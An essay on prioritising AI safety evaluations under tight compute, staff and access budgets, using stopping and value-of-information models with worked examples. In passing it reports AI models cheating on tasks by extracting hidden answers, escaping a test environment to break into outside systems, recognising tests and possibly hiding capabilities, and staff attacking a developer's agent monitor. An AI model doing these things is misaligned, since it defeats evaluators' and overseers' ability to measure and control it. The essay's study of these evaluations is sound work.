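# Prioritising Safety Evaluations and Compute When Both Are Scarce

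## What is scarce, what competes for it, and how chances decline

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to behave in ways its developer does not want, or whether the safeguards around it work. Developers run these tests on their own models, usually before release. Outside organisations also run them, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and the nonprofit METR. Neither the developers nor the outside organisations have enough staff, computing power and time to run every evaluation worth running. Mathematicians and operations researchers have studied this kind of problem since the 1950s. Optimal stopping problems are about when to end a search, scheduling problems are about the order in which to do jobs, and "bandit" problems (named after slot machines) are about which of several uncertain projects to work on next.

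Suppose a team has two evaluator-weeks left before a model release and wants to run five evaluations. Three test whether the model can break into a simulated company network, slip harmful code past the software that monitors it, or guide a novice through a dangerous biology protocol. The other two measure how persuasive the model is and how well it does on a coding benchmark whose questions have begun to circulate online. Each evaluation would take one evaluator about a week, so the team can run only two of the five before the release.

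### What an evaluation uses up

In the simplest design, evaluators give the model a set of tasks and score the results. Models do not respond the same way every time, so evaluators repeat each task and average the scores. In *Optimal stopping*, AISI calls each run a trial, so 200 tasks repeated ten times make 2,000 trials. Every trial uses tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and developers charge for them. The bill grows quickly when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools before it finishes. AISI reports that some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, while faster release cycles leave less time to run them.

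In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in step with the time a skilled person would take: thousands for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work, billions for a week's. A cap on tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Around 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite of narrow hacking problems needed a budget of at least 10 million tokens. No model finished a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased AISI's estimate of the longest hacking task that frontier models complete reliably (80% of the time) from about 2 hours to about 14. Evaluators who limit tokens can thus underestimate a model's capability. However, on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's performance levelled off within its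 usual budget.

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of 21,730 agent runs at about $40,000, covering nine models and nine benchmarks with each combination run once. Running each combination eight times would cost roughly $320,000. Repetition is hard to skip because, on one test of customer-service agents, the success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed consistently over eight runs. One pass through PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate twenty machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. Spending more does not reliably improve results. On one web-browsing benchmark, one agent reached 40% accuracy for $1,577 and another reached 42% for $171. Universities and small testing bodies often cannot afford such sums. Large developers can, but their safety work still competes with training and products for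 computing power.

People are scarce everywhere. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which outside evaluators worked inside a developer's offices. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, to find weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The incident was so large that the investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Cotra (2026) mentions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that some of her colleagues at METR had spent "the last few months" on one investigation of Anthropic.

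METR is hiring heavily, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). AI has not yet removed the need for people to design evaluations. When METR asked models to invent new ones, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Access time is also scarce, because an outside body can test an unreleased model only while the developer lets it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators of two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had one week. It adds that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time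 to design new methods, adapt old ones or re-run tests that failed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that studies of human misuse understate what real adversaries could do when participants have too little time to reach full working speed.

More recent windows have been somewhat longer. METR (2026) had ten business days to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 and used five test tasks. METR (2026) also had ten days with Claude Mythos 5.1, but ran only a few evaluations and relied mainly on information from Anthropic. Ten business days is two working weeks for one evaluator, so the team with two evaluator-weeks is not far from real practice. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that legislators set a minimum testing period, starting at 10 calendar days and possibly rising to 90. Such a rule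 would lengthen the window without adding evaluators.

### Items, slots and probabilities

The same few quantities describe all these cases. An item is a piece of work that competes for capacity, such as one evaluation, one experiment or one agent run. A slot is a unit of the scarce capacity. Each slot serves one item at a time, and *m* slots are available in each period. One evaluator working for two weeks gives *m* = 1 for two periods, while two evaluators working for one week give *m* = 2 for one period. The total capacity is the same, but only the single evaluator can use the first week's results to choose the second week's work.

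An item has a value *v*, which the team gains if the item succeeds, and uses an amount *c* of money or slots. When *c* counts slots, it is the item's duration. The success probability *p* is the chance that the item achieves its purpose if it gets the capacity it needs now. This chance may depend on the time *t* and the number *k* of failed attempts so far, so the full notation is *p*(*t*, *k*). If *c* is in money, serving an item now brings an expected gain of *pv* − *c*. If *c* is in slots, the natural way to compare items is by *pv*/*c*, the expected value per slot.

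An evaluation succeeds if it does its job, for instance by giving a measurement solid enough to support a decision, whether or not the model passes. It can fail even when everyone has worked as planned. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, and found that the model cheated often, for example by extracting hidden answers. Counting the cheating as failure gave an estimate of about 11 hours, counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and discarding those runs gave 71 hours, with an upper confidence limit of 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The evaluation slot had still been used, although other evidence let METR reach a judgement about the model's risks.

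With invented numbers, and one slot per item, the list of the team with two evaluator-weeks might look like this:

| Evaluation | Value *v* | *p* in week 1 | *p* in week 2 | *pv* in week 1 | *pv* in week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network break-in | 10 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Getting past the monitor | 8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Biology guidance | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Coding benchmark | 6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
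| Persuasion | 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

### Decline by waiting, by failure and by deadline

Two of the chances in the table fall between the weeks through decline by waiting, which means that *p* falls as *t* grows, whether or not anyone works on the item. The monitor test is meant to get a flaw repaired before release, and a flaw found in the second week leaves little time for repairs. The coding benchmark suffers from leakage. Once its questions enter a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than skill. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI built an internal hacking test called ExploitBench to answer the objection that models had already seen the vulnerabilities in older tests.

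Tests also become less useful as models improve. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The tasks did not provide one, and METR concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks to get a bound from testing alone. Findings also lose some of their usefulness with time. METR (2026) made its observations on an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 by September 23, but they did not appear until November 9. By then METR had already published a broader assessment that drew on much more internal information.

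Decline by failure works differently. Here *p* falls only because attempts have failed, and an item that nobody works on keeps its chance indefinitely. Suppose evaluators think it 50% likely that a model has some hidden capability, and suppose that one careful attempt would draw the capability out 40% of the time if it exists. The first attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Each failure is evidence that there is nothing to find. Write *q* for the initial belief and *s* for the chance that an attempt works if the capability is there. By Bayes' rule, the belief after *k* failures is

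*q*ₖ = *q*(1 − *s*)ᵏ / (1 − *q* + *q*(1 − *s*)ᵏ),

and the next attempt succeeds with probability *s* × *q*ₖ. After one, two and three failures the belief drops from 0.50 to 0.38, 0.26 and 0.18, and the chance of success on the next attempt drops to 0.15, 0.11 and 0.07.

How fast this happens depends heavily on *s*. If the attempts get so few tokens that each would reveal a real capability only 5% of the time, three failures lower the belief from 0.50 to just 0.46. The token results make this a practical worry. AISI points out that a failed run may only mean the budget was too small. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes the same ambiguity when extra compute brings no improvement, since the cause may be the model or the way the evaluators set up the test. A team that treats failures on small token budgets as strong evidence will give up too early.

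In decline by deadline, the chance holds steady until a date *D* and is zero afterwards, as when access to an unreleased model ends on the tenth business day. An item that takes *d* days must start by *D* − *d*, so a six-day evaluation that has not started by the morning of the sixth day is already lost, even though five working days remain. Technically this is an extreme form of decline by waiting, but it calls for different reasoning because delay does no harm until the last possible start and then eliminates the chance entirely, rather than lowering it a little each day.

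One item can decline in several of these ways at once, as the search for a hidden capability does when access to the model is about to end, but the kind of decline still determines which theorems apply. For items that change only when someone works on them, John Gittins and his collaborators showed in the 1970s that it is optimal to score each item separately and work on the one with the highest score, provided that there is one slot, the items are independent and future rewards are discounted at a constant rate. If items also decline while they wait, working on one changes what all the others will be worth, so the proof fails and there is no such general guarantee. For items with deadlines, the relevant results come from scheduling theory and depend mainly on durations and due dates.

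### Rules for choosing, and what the team is after

A policy specifies which items get the available slots in every situation the team might reach. An index policy scores each item using only that item's own state and gives the slots to the items with the highest scores. It is easy to compute because adding a sixth evaluation to the list does not change the scores of the other five. A stopping rule specifies when to give up on an item or end a search, for example after three failed attempts.

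The greedy rule picks the item with the highest expected value now. It is an index policy, with *pv* as the score when all items take one slot. For a lone evaluator working from the table, it chooses the network test in week 1 and the biology test in week 2, for an expected total of 7.0 + 5.0 = 12.0. The evaluator would do better to run the monitor test first, because its chance is about to fall sharply, and then the network test, which can wait, for an expected total of 6.4 + 7.0 = 13.4. The greedy rule does worse here only because choosing one test delays another. Two evaluators working side by side for one week would get 13.4 from it too, since they would run the network and monitor tests at the same time.

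These totals assume that the team wants to maximise the total value of its successes. But a developer with several designs for a monitor may need only one that works, and a second would add little. If two designs have independent chances of 0.7 and 0.5, the expected number of successes is 1.2, but the chance of at least one is 0.85. If the developer tries one first and it works, the other slot is free for something else.

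In a search for one hidden thing, the items are no longer independent, because finding nothing in one place raises the chances that it is in another. Suppose investigators know that a model has a serious flaw and put the chances that it lies in three parts of the system at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If they search the most likely part thoroughly and find nothing, the chances for the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. The investigators want to minimise the time until they find the flaw.

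The same list of evaluations can inform different decisions. If the developer would postpone the release after any single alarming result, the remaining evaluations become much less urgent once the team has found one. If the developer instead wants to know which safeguards to strengthen, each additional alarming result is still useful.

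## What a safety evaluation is worth

The two-week example used invented values, but a team using any allocation rule has to find a value for each item. Decision analysts start from the decisions that a result could change. The value of information is what a decision-maker can expect to gain by learning something before choosing. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites Schlaifer (1959) for the usual measure, the expected monetary benefit to someone who is neutral about risk. For someone who dislikes risk, analysts use expected utility or the highest price that person should pay for the information.

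An evaluation that cannot change a decision has no value as a guide to that decision, however accurate it is. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) therefore recommends that designers identify who will use the result and for what before working out the threat, the capabilities it requires and the score that would count as dangerous.

*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to a firm that runs AI agents, where an evaluation has value only if it leads to a repair that would not otherwise have been made. Over five months, the firm received findings every fortnight but changed its production system only three times. More frequent testing would probably have added little, although the firm may have bundled many repairs into each change.

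One evaluation can also inform several decisions. harrymayne1's *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* argues that evaluations direct researchers and grants towards the threats that look most severe, so a test that exaggerates one threat takes effort away from others. A result that comes too late for a release decision may still help guide research and funding.

### A release decision in numbers

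Suppose a developer thinks a new model is dangerous with probability 0.05. Releasing the model brings a benefit of 20, but if it is dangerous, release also causes harm of 1,000. Holding it back is worth 0. Without a test, the expected value of release is 20 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −30, so the developer should hold the model back.

Now suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and falsely flags 10% of safe ones. There are four possible outcomes:

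| | Safe model | Dangerous model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.855 | 0.005 | 0.860 |
| Flagged | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.140 |

If the developer releases the model only when it passes, the expected value is 20 × 0.860 − 1,000 × 0.005 = 12.2. Holding was worth 0, so the test is worth 12.2.

If the test catches only 50% of dangerous models, a dangerous model passes with probability 0.025 and the total chance of a pass is 0.880. Releasing after a pass would then be worth 17.6 − 25 = −7.4, so the developer should hold whatever the result, and the test is worth 0. For a detection rate *d*, releasing after a pass is worth 17.1 − 49(1 − *d*), which reaches zero when *d* is about 65%.

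The cut-off for release is a 2% chance of danger, because release offers a benefit of 20 against a potential loss of 1,000. A pass on the better test lowers the chance of danger from 5% to 0.6%, while a pass on the weaker one lowers it only to 2.8%. A developer who mistook the weaker test for the better one would release after a pass and do worse than with no test.

A perfect test would let the developer release every safe model and no dangerous one, for an expected value of 0.95 × 20 = 19. Health economists call this the expected value of perfect information. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* describes it as an upper bound on what a health system should pay for further evidence. The 12.2 is the expected value of sample information, which *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines as the expected benefit of collecting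 one specific dataset.

The figure of 12.2 is the evaluation's *v* in the previous section's notation, and it already accounts for the test's mistakes. The success probability *p* is only the chance that the team gets a usable result before the decision. If *p* is 0.7, the evaluation's expected value is about 8.5 before costs.

All of this value comes from cases where a model passes, because without a test the developer would withhold the model. If the chance of danger were 1%, the developer would release by default, and the value would come from cases where the test flags a model. The better test would then be worth 6.8, and even the one that catches half of dangerous models would be worth 2.9. The break-even detection rate would fall to about 20%.

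That difference matters because evaluations are better at finding capabilities than at ruling them out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can establish a minimum for a model's capabilities but not a maximum. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software vulnerabilities. With better supporting tools, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Evaluations are therefore a better reason to stop a release that would otherwise go ahead than to release a model the developer would otherwise hold back.

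Information is usually worth most when the decision is close. Bickel, in *Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information*, reports that in a simple choice between accepting and rejecting an option, perfect information is worth most when the two look equally good. In the release example, a perfect test is worth 19.6 at that point, which is a 2% chance of danger, and 9.8 at a 1% chance. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model did not cross its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Another good biology test would therefore have been worth more for that model than for its predecessors.

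### How the value falls

An evaluation can lose its value if the developer decides without the result. If the developer in the example must choose before the test is finished, it holds the model and gains nothing. A late result helps only if the developer can reopen the decision, and by then a newer model may have reduced the benefit of release. Even a timely result can have no effect, because other priorities may override accurate findings, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out.

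Tests also saturate, meaning they stop separating the best models from one another. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured this on 60 language-model benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They divided the gap between the first and fifth best scores by its estimated standard error to get *R*, then computed an index, exp(−*R*²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the error. The index was at least 0.7 on 29 of the benchmarks, which means the gap was smaller than about 0.6 standard errors.

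Saturation affected 43% of benchmarks released in the past two years and 55% of those more than five years old, although the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help.

A saturated benchmark can still be accurate, because if every leading model has a dangerous skill, every leading model should score high. The benchmark becomes less useful when harmless models also reach the alarming score, which raises the false-flag rate. In the release example, raising that rate from 10% to 50% cuts the test's value from 12.2 to 4.6, and at about 74% the test is worth nothing. Anthropic met a version of this problem with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. On a test of influence campaigns, a variant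 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals scored in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. The score was hard to interpret because the test appeared saturated and relied on simulation.

When models can recognise tests, the main risk is a lower detection rate, because a dangerous model that knows it is being tested may behave well or deliberately underperform. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of 413 test interactions and 333 real ones, and asked them questions such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. Each model's score was roughly the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored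 highest.

That experiment measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, which is weak evidence of whether they do so unprompted or act on it. There is some evidence that they do. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) cites Anthropic's own audits, in which investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity. The model's awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice it made in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic did not report the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 talked about being tested much more than earlier models did, but with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

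Suppose that, in the release example, the test catches 90% of the dangerous models that do not recognise it and none of those that do. The test becomes worthless once more than about 28% of dangerous models recognise it and hide. The 43% from the audits cannot be used in this calculation, because awareness can shape a model's choice without leading it to conceal anything. Without a measurement of concealment, evaluators do not know whether they are above or below the 28% threshold.

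Delaying an evaluation makes it worth less, because saturation and recognition both get worse as new models appear. A team can record this loss as a lower *v* or a lower *p*, as long as it doesn't count the same loss twice.

### Weighing value against burden

Regulators face the same question from the other side, since they must decide how much testing to demand. The European Union's AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks, and EU law obliges the regulator to keep its demands proportionate. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, a Policy Forum paper in *Science*, work out what this means for evaluations. They set three conditions:

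- **Suitable:** the evaluation gives at least a minimum of information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. A saturated test does badly on sensitivity.
- **Necessary:** no other evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome. Burden includes computing power, staff time and interference with the provider's business.
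- **Balanced:** the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit, given how risky the model seems and how much the provider can afford.

One example is a criminal who uses a model to find unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, a cheap test, shows the model the code segments that contain planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in reality, but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is more realistic and harder to set up. CyberGym covers the most vulnerabilities and appears to cost the most. All three can be necessary, because each can provide a level of information that the other two can't provide at a lower cost. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval first and the others only if there are signs of higher risk.

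Value of information helps to explain the appeal of starting with a test that uses few resources. Suppose a screening test misses only 1% of dangerous models but flags half of the safe ones. In the release example, this test is worth 9.0. If the developer then gives the original test only to flagged models, and the two tests err independently, the original test adds 3.7, compared with the 12.2 it was worth alone. The values of evaluations that inform the same decision therefore overlap, and a team that added the two tests' separate values would get 21.2 instead of the correct 12.7.

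Mougan and colleagues say that weighing informational value against burden remains an open problem. Their framework also measures how much a test reveals about the risk, which can be a lot even when no decision depends on the result. A value-of-information analysis avoids this problem by counting only the result's effect on decisions, but it needs probabilities and losses that the legal framework does not require.

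### How a tight budget delays detection

A developer that evaluates successive models wants to know when one first crosses a danger threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, put danger on a single scale and give the tests a sensitivity *r*(*u*) at each level *u*. If the threshold is *y*\* and the model's true level is *y*, the chance that no test reveals the crossing is

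exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*.

Tests for danger levels far below the threshold don't help detect when danger crosses it. In one illustration, the danger scale runs to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by one level per period. A testing programme with steady sensitivity detects the crossing after 0.5 periods on average. A programme a quarter as sensitive takes 1.5 periods and misses the crossing just under 10% of the time. If sensitivity drops sharply above level 6, the more sensitive programme misses about 10% of crossings and the less sensitive one misses 40%. If the threshold is also well above that level, both miss more than 80%.

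*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates evaluations on a limited budget from 2025 to 2030, in three-month steps. It uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would take. That length doubles about every seven months, and the cost of testing a task doubles with its length. A full evaluation covers everything from tasks the model completes 90% of the time to tasks it completes 10% of the time. When money is short, evaluators drop the hardest tasks first. Halving the budget therefore removes roughly the top doubling in task length, or about seven months of progress on the assumed trend.

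The simulated evaluators look for a model that can complete two-week tasks half the time, and Bova compares two ways of reading their results. The first fits a curve to success rates across task lengths and estimates where it crosses 50%. Evaluators using this method detected such a model at about the right time, even under large budget cuts. The second adds up success rates weighted by difficulty, to imitate the common practice of setting a pass mark on a benchmark. It worked well only with nearly the full budget. With less, detection came later, and the evaluators were increasingly likely not to detect such a model by 2030.

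The curve-fitting method may work less well in practice than it did here. Bova generated the simulated successes from a curve of the same shape, so extrapolating to the missing hard tasks was bound to work fairly well. Real results can be much less orderly. For example, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely depending on how it counted cheating. The finding about weighted scores is more robust, because removing the hardest tasks removes the points a model would need to reach the pass mark.

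### When rough numbers are enough

The obvious objection to these calculations is that nobody knows whether the 0.05 or the 1,000 is right. Bova and colleagues used thresholds for capability instead of risk partly because data on the resulting harms are lacking. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states many of its main conclusions in words, such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". In the release example, "very unlikely" could mean a 1% chance of danger, in which case the developer should release by default, or a 4% chance, in which case it should hold.

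One reply is that rough estimates are better than none. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) takes this view of its own simple risk model, but urges caution where conclusions are sensitive to the details. A team choosing its next evaluation can use even rougher estimates, because it only needs to know which option is worth more. If one evaluation seems five times as valuable as another, both estimates can be wrong by a factor of two in opposite directions and the ranking will still be correct. An error that multiplies every value by the same number doesn't change the ranking.

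But an error in the size of the catastrophe does not multiply every value by the same number. Here are the original test and the screening test again, each used alone, with different losses from releasing a dangerous model:

| Loss | Original test | Screening test |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 14.7 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 12.2 | 9.0 |
| 2,000 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 7.5 |

Doubling the loss from 1,000 to 2,000 reverses the ranking, even though both tests concern the same model and danger. As the loss grows, missing a dangerous model matters more relative to falsely flagging a safe one. At 4,000, a pass on the original test no longer justifies release. A team can check for such reversals by repeating the ranking with several plausible losses. If the same evaluation comes first every time, uncertainty about the loss does not affect which evaluation should get the next slot.

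The reply is even weaker when the evaluations concern different harms. Estimates of the damage from an engineered pathogen and from mass persuasion could each be wrong by a factor of a hundred, for unrelated reasons, so a fivefold difference between the evaluations' estimated values would mean little. A developer also cannot use ratios between evaluations to decide whether the best one is worth running, or whether the computing power would do more good elsewhere. Those decisions require estimating the evaluation's value on the same scale as the alternatives.

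## When to give up on a single item

Suppose a team has only one item to work on. Each attempt uses resources worth *c*, a success is worth *v* and ends the work, and the team may stop at any time. The resources already used do not affect whether to continue, because stopping will not recover them.

The one-step look-ahead rule compares stopping now with making one more attempt and then stopping. The extra attempt has an expected value of *pv* and uses resources worth *c*, so the team tries again only while *pv* is at least *c*.

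### Why one step can be enough

The rule leaves out everything after the next attempt, so it can give the wrong answer. It is optimal in the monotone case, where an attempt that is not worth making now will never become worth making. Yuan-Shih Chow and Herbert Robbins studied this case in the early 1960s. *Great Expectations* (1971), the standard text they wrote with David Siegmund, covers the wider theory of optimal stopping.

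Suppose *n* attempts at an item have failed. Let *p*ₙ be the chance that the next attempt succeeds, and let *g*ₙ = *p*ₙ*v* − *c* be its expected net gain.

1. Success ends the work, so all the team can learn while it is still working is that another attempt has failed. Every plan therefore amounts to a maximum number of attempts.
2. A plan's value is the sum of the net gains of the attempts it allows, each multiplied by the chance that the team gets that far without succeeding.
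3. If *g*ₙ is negative, then in the monotone case all later gains are negative too. Any plan that includes another attempt is worth less than 0, which is what stopping is worth, so the team should stop.
4. If *g*ₙ is zero or more, making one attempt and then stopping is at least as good as stopping now, so the team loses nothing by going on.

The monotone case holds whether *p* falls with each failed attempt or with time spent waiting, as long as *v* and *c* stay fixed. If *p* never changes, the team should either never start or keep trying until it succeeds.

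### Five failures and out

Take an item that is feasible with probability 0.5, and suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3 if it is. Success is worth 20 and an attempt costs 1. Updated as in the earlier hidden-capability example, the belief that the item is feasible after *n* failures is

*q*ₙ = 0.5 × 0.7ⁿ / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7ⁿ).

| Failures so far | Belief that the item is feasible | Chance the next attempt succeeds | Expected value of the next attempt |
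|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.124 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.099 | 1.97 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.077 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.058 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.043 | 0.86 |

Another attempt is worth making while 0.3 × *q*ₙ × 20 is at least 1, so the belief *q*ₙ must be at least 0.167. The team therefore stops after five failures. This plan succeeds about 42% of the time, uses 3.9 attempts on average and has an expected net value of 4.43. Allowing a sixth attempt would reduce that value to 4.35.

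When the team stops, there is still a 14% chance that the item was feasible. If the item is a search for a dangerous capability, the search ended because continuing was no longer worthwhile, so the evaluators should report a 14% chance that the capability is present, not that it is absent.

Doubling the value of success to 40 justifies only two more attempts, because each failure multiplies the odds of feasibility by 0.7. The team should persist longest when the chance that an attempt works on a feasible item is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.6. At 0.1, it should stop after one failure, because further attempts are too unlikely to succeed to be worth making. At 0.6, it should stop after three, because each failure is strong evidence that the item is infeasible.

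### When the first attempt looks unprofitable

Now suppose the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.05 and the second with probability 0.40, with *v* = 20 and *c* = 2. The first attempt has an expected net gain of 0.05 × 20 − 2 = −1, so a team following the one-step rule gives up before starting. But the second attempt has an expected net gain of 6, and the team reaches it 95% of the time, so the two-attempt plan has an expected net gain of −1 + 0.95 × 6 = 4.7.

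Some agent runs need a long set-up before they can succeed. An agent attacking a network may use most of its token budget mapping machines and collecting passwords before it has any chance of reaching its target. AISI's simulated network attack took at least 30 million tokens to finish. If evaluators had checked after every million tokens and continued only when the next million was likely to produce a success, they would have stopped every run at the start.

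The team can instead look further ahead by working out what it would gain in total from allowing at most one, two, three or more attempts, and continue if any of these totals is positive. If the team learns only whether each attempt succeeded or failed, every plan amounts to a maximum number of attempts, so comparing the totals finds the best plan. If a run also shows signs of progress, a plan that responds to them can be worth more than any fixed maximum.

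Looking further ahead can also become an excuse for never stopping, since someone can always say that the next attempt will succeed. A team can guard against this by writing down beforehand when it expects the chance of success to improve, and giving up if it hasn't improved by then.

One-step look-ahead can also fail when there are several items to choose from, as Scully and Terenin (2025) show in *The Gittins Index*.

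### Does an agent's chance of success fall as it works?

Survival analysts describe this sort of decline with a hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next short stretch given no failure so far. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the idea to METR's data on software tasks and found that a constant hazard rate fitted well. With a constant hazard rate, each agent has a half-life, the length of task it completes half the time, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would complete two-hour tasks a quarter of the time.

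Ord measured task length by how long a person would need, not by how long the agent had been running. His half-life therefore does not give evaluators a reason to abandon a run partway through. Suppose an agent with a one-hour half-life is halfway through a two-hour task. If evaluators can see that it has made no fatal mistake, its chance of success has risen from 25% to 50%. If they cannot tell, the chance is still 25%, but they have already spent much of the compute. Either way, continuing is a better use of compute than starting was. Evaluators should be more pessimistic if they see evidence of a fatal mistake, or if a run goes on long after successful runs have usually finished.

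In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. He drew on a new analysis that had fitted curves that let the hazard change. A shape parameter of 1 means the hazard is constant, and a value below 1 means it falls. The estimates clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and were about 0.37 for people.

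Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curves cannot support this conclusion. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern, a possibility Ord raised in a 2025 footnote. Suppose an agent gets through each hour of work with probability 0.9 on half the tasks and 0.1 on the rest. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. The hazard seems to fall from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second, although it is constant on every task. Zhao proves that a fitted shape of 0.6 is only a lower limit on the shape within tasks, so the true hazard could be falling, constant or rising.

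Running the same task repeatedly helps separate these possibilities. If tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, an agent that succeeds once on a task will usually succeed again. Zhao used this agreement between runs to re-analyse METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard. For some of the strongest models, the estimates suggested a rising hazard. In the newer of METR's two data releases, however, that result disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on.

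Even repeated runs cannot settle the matter unless we assume that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times each at two lengths, 24 and 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs at the shorter length, but in only 573 of 800 at the longer one. Most of the difference seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model showed a larger gap between 48 and 96 steps.

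In the long runs on at least some chains, errors also built up faster in the second half than in the first. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell back to the level of a short task. Chains of arithmetic are very different from agent work, but the result suggests that restarting from a checked midpoint may sometimes be better than persisting or giving up.

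### Measuring the chance inside a run

The stopping rule depends on the agent's chance of success from its current position. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They rebuilt the state of failed coding runs at many points, restarted the agent from each point and counted how often it succeeded. For one agent, they did this on 47 failed runs, with about 331 restarts per run. Every run had a point after which they could say with 95% confidence that the chance of success was below 15%.

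Reading the transcript was a poor way to find where a run went wrong. Four leading models marked the first mistake in each run, but the chance of success did not fall at 64 of the 95 marked steps tested. Two of the models also marked mistakes in eight out of ten successful runs. In a calculation from the recorded runs, starting again once a fresh attempt had become more promising than continuing raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57. Starting again where a model had marked a mistake lowered it slightly. However, measuring the chance of success directly takes 331 restarts per run, which is far too many for a live stopping rule.

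The same experiment suggests that a team can learn a lot from whole attempts. The agent tried 150 tasks eight times each, solving 77 every time and 28 never. It failed about 32% of all runs, so roughly 58% of its failures were on the 28 tasks it never solved. One failed run would therefore raise the chance that a task was one of those 28 from 19% to about 58%.

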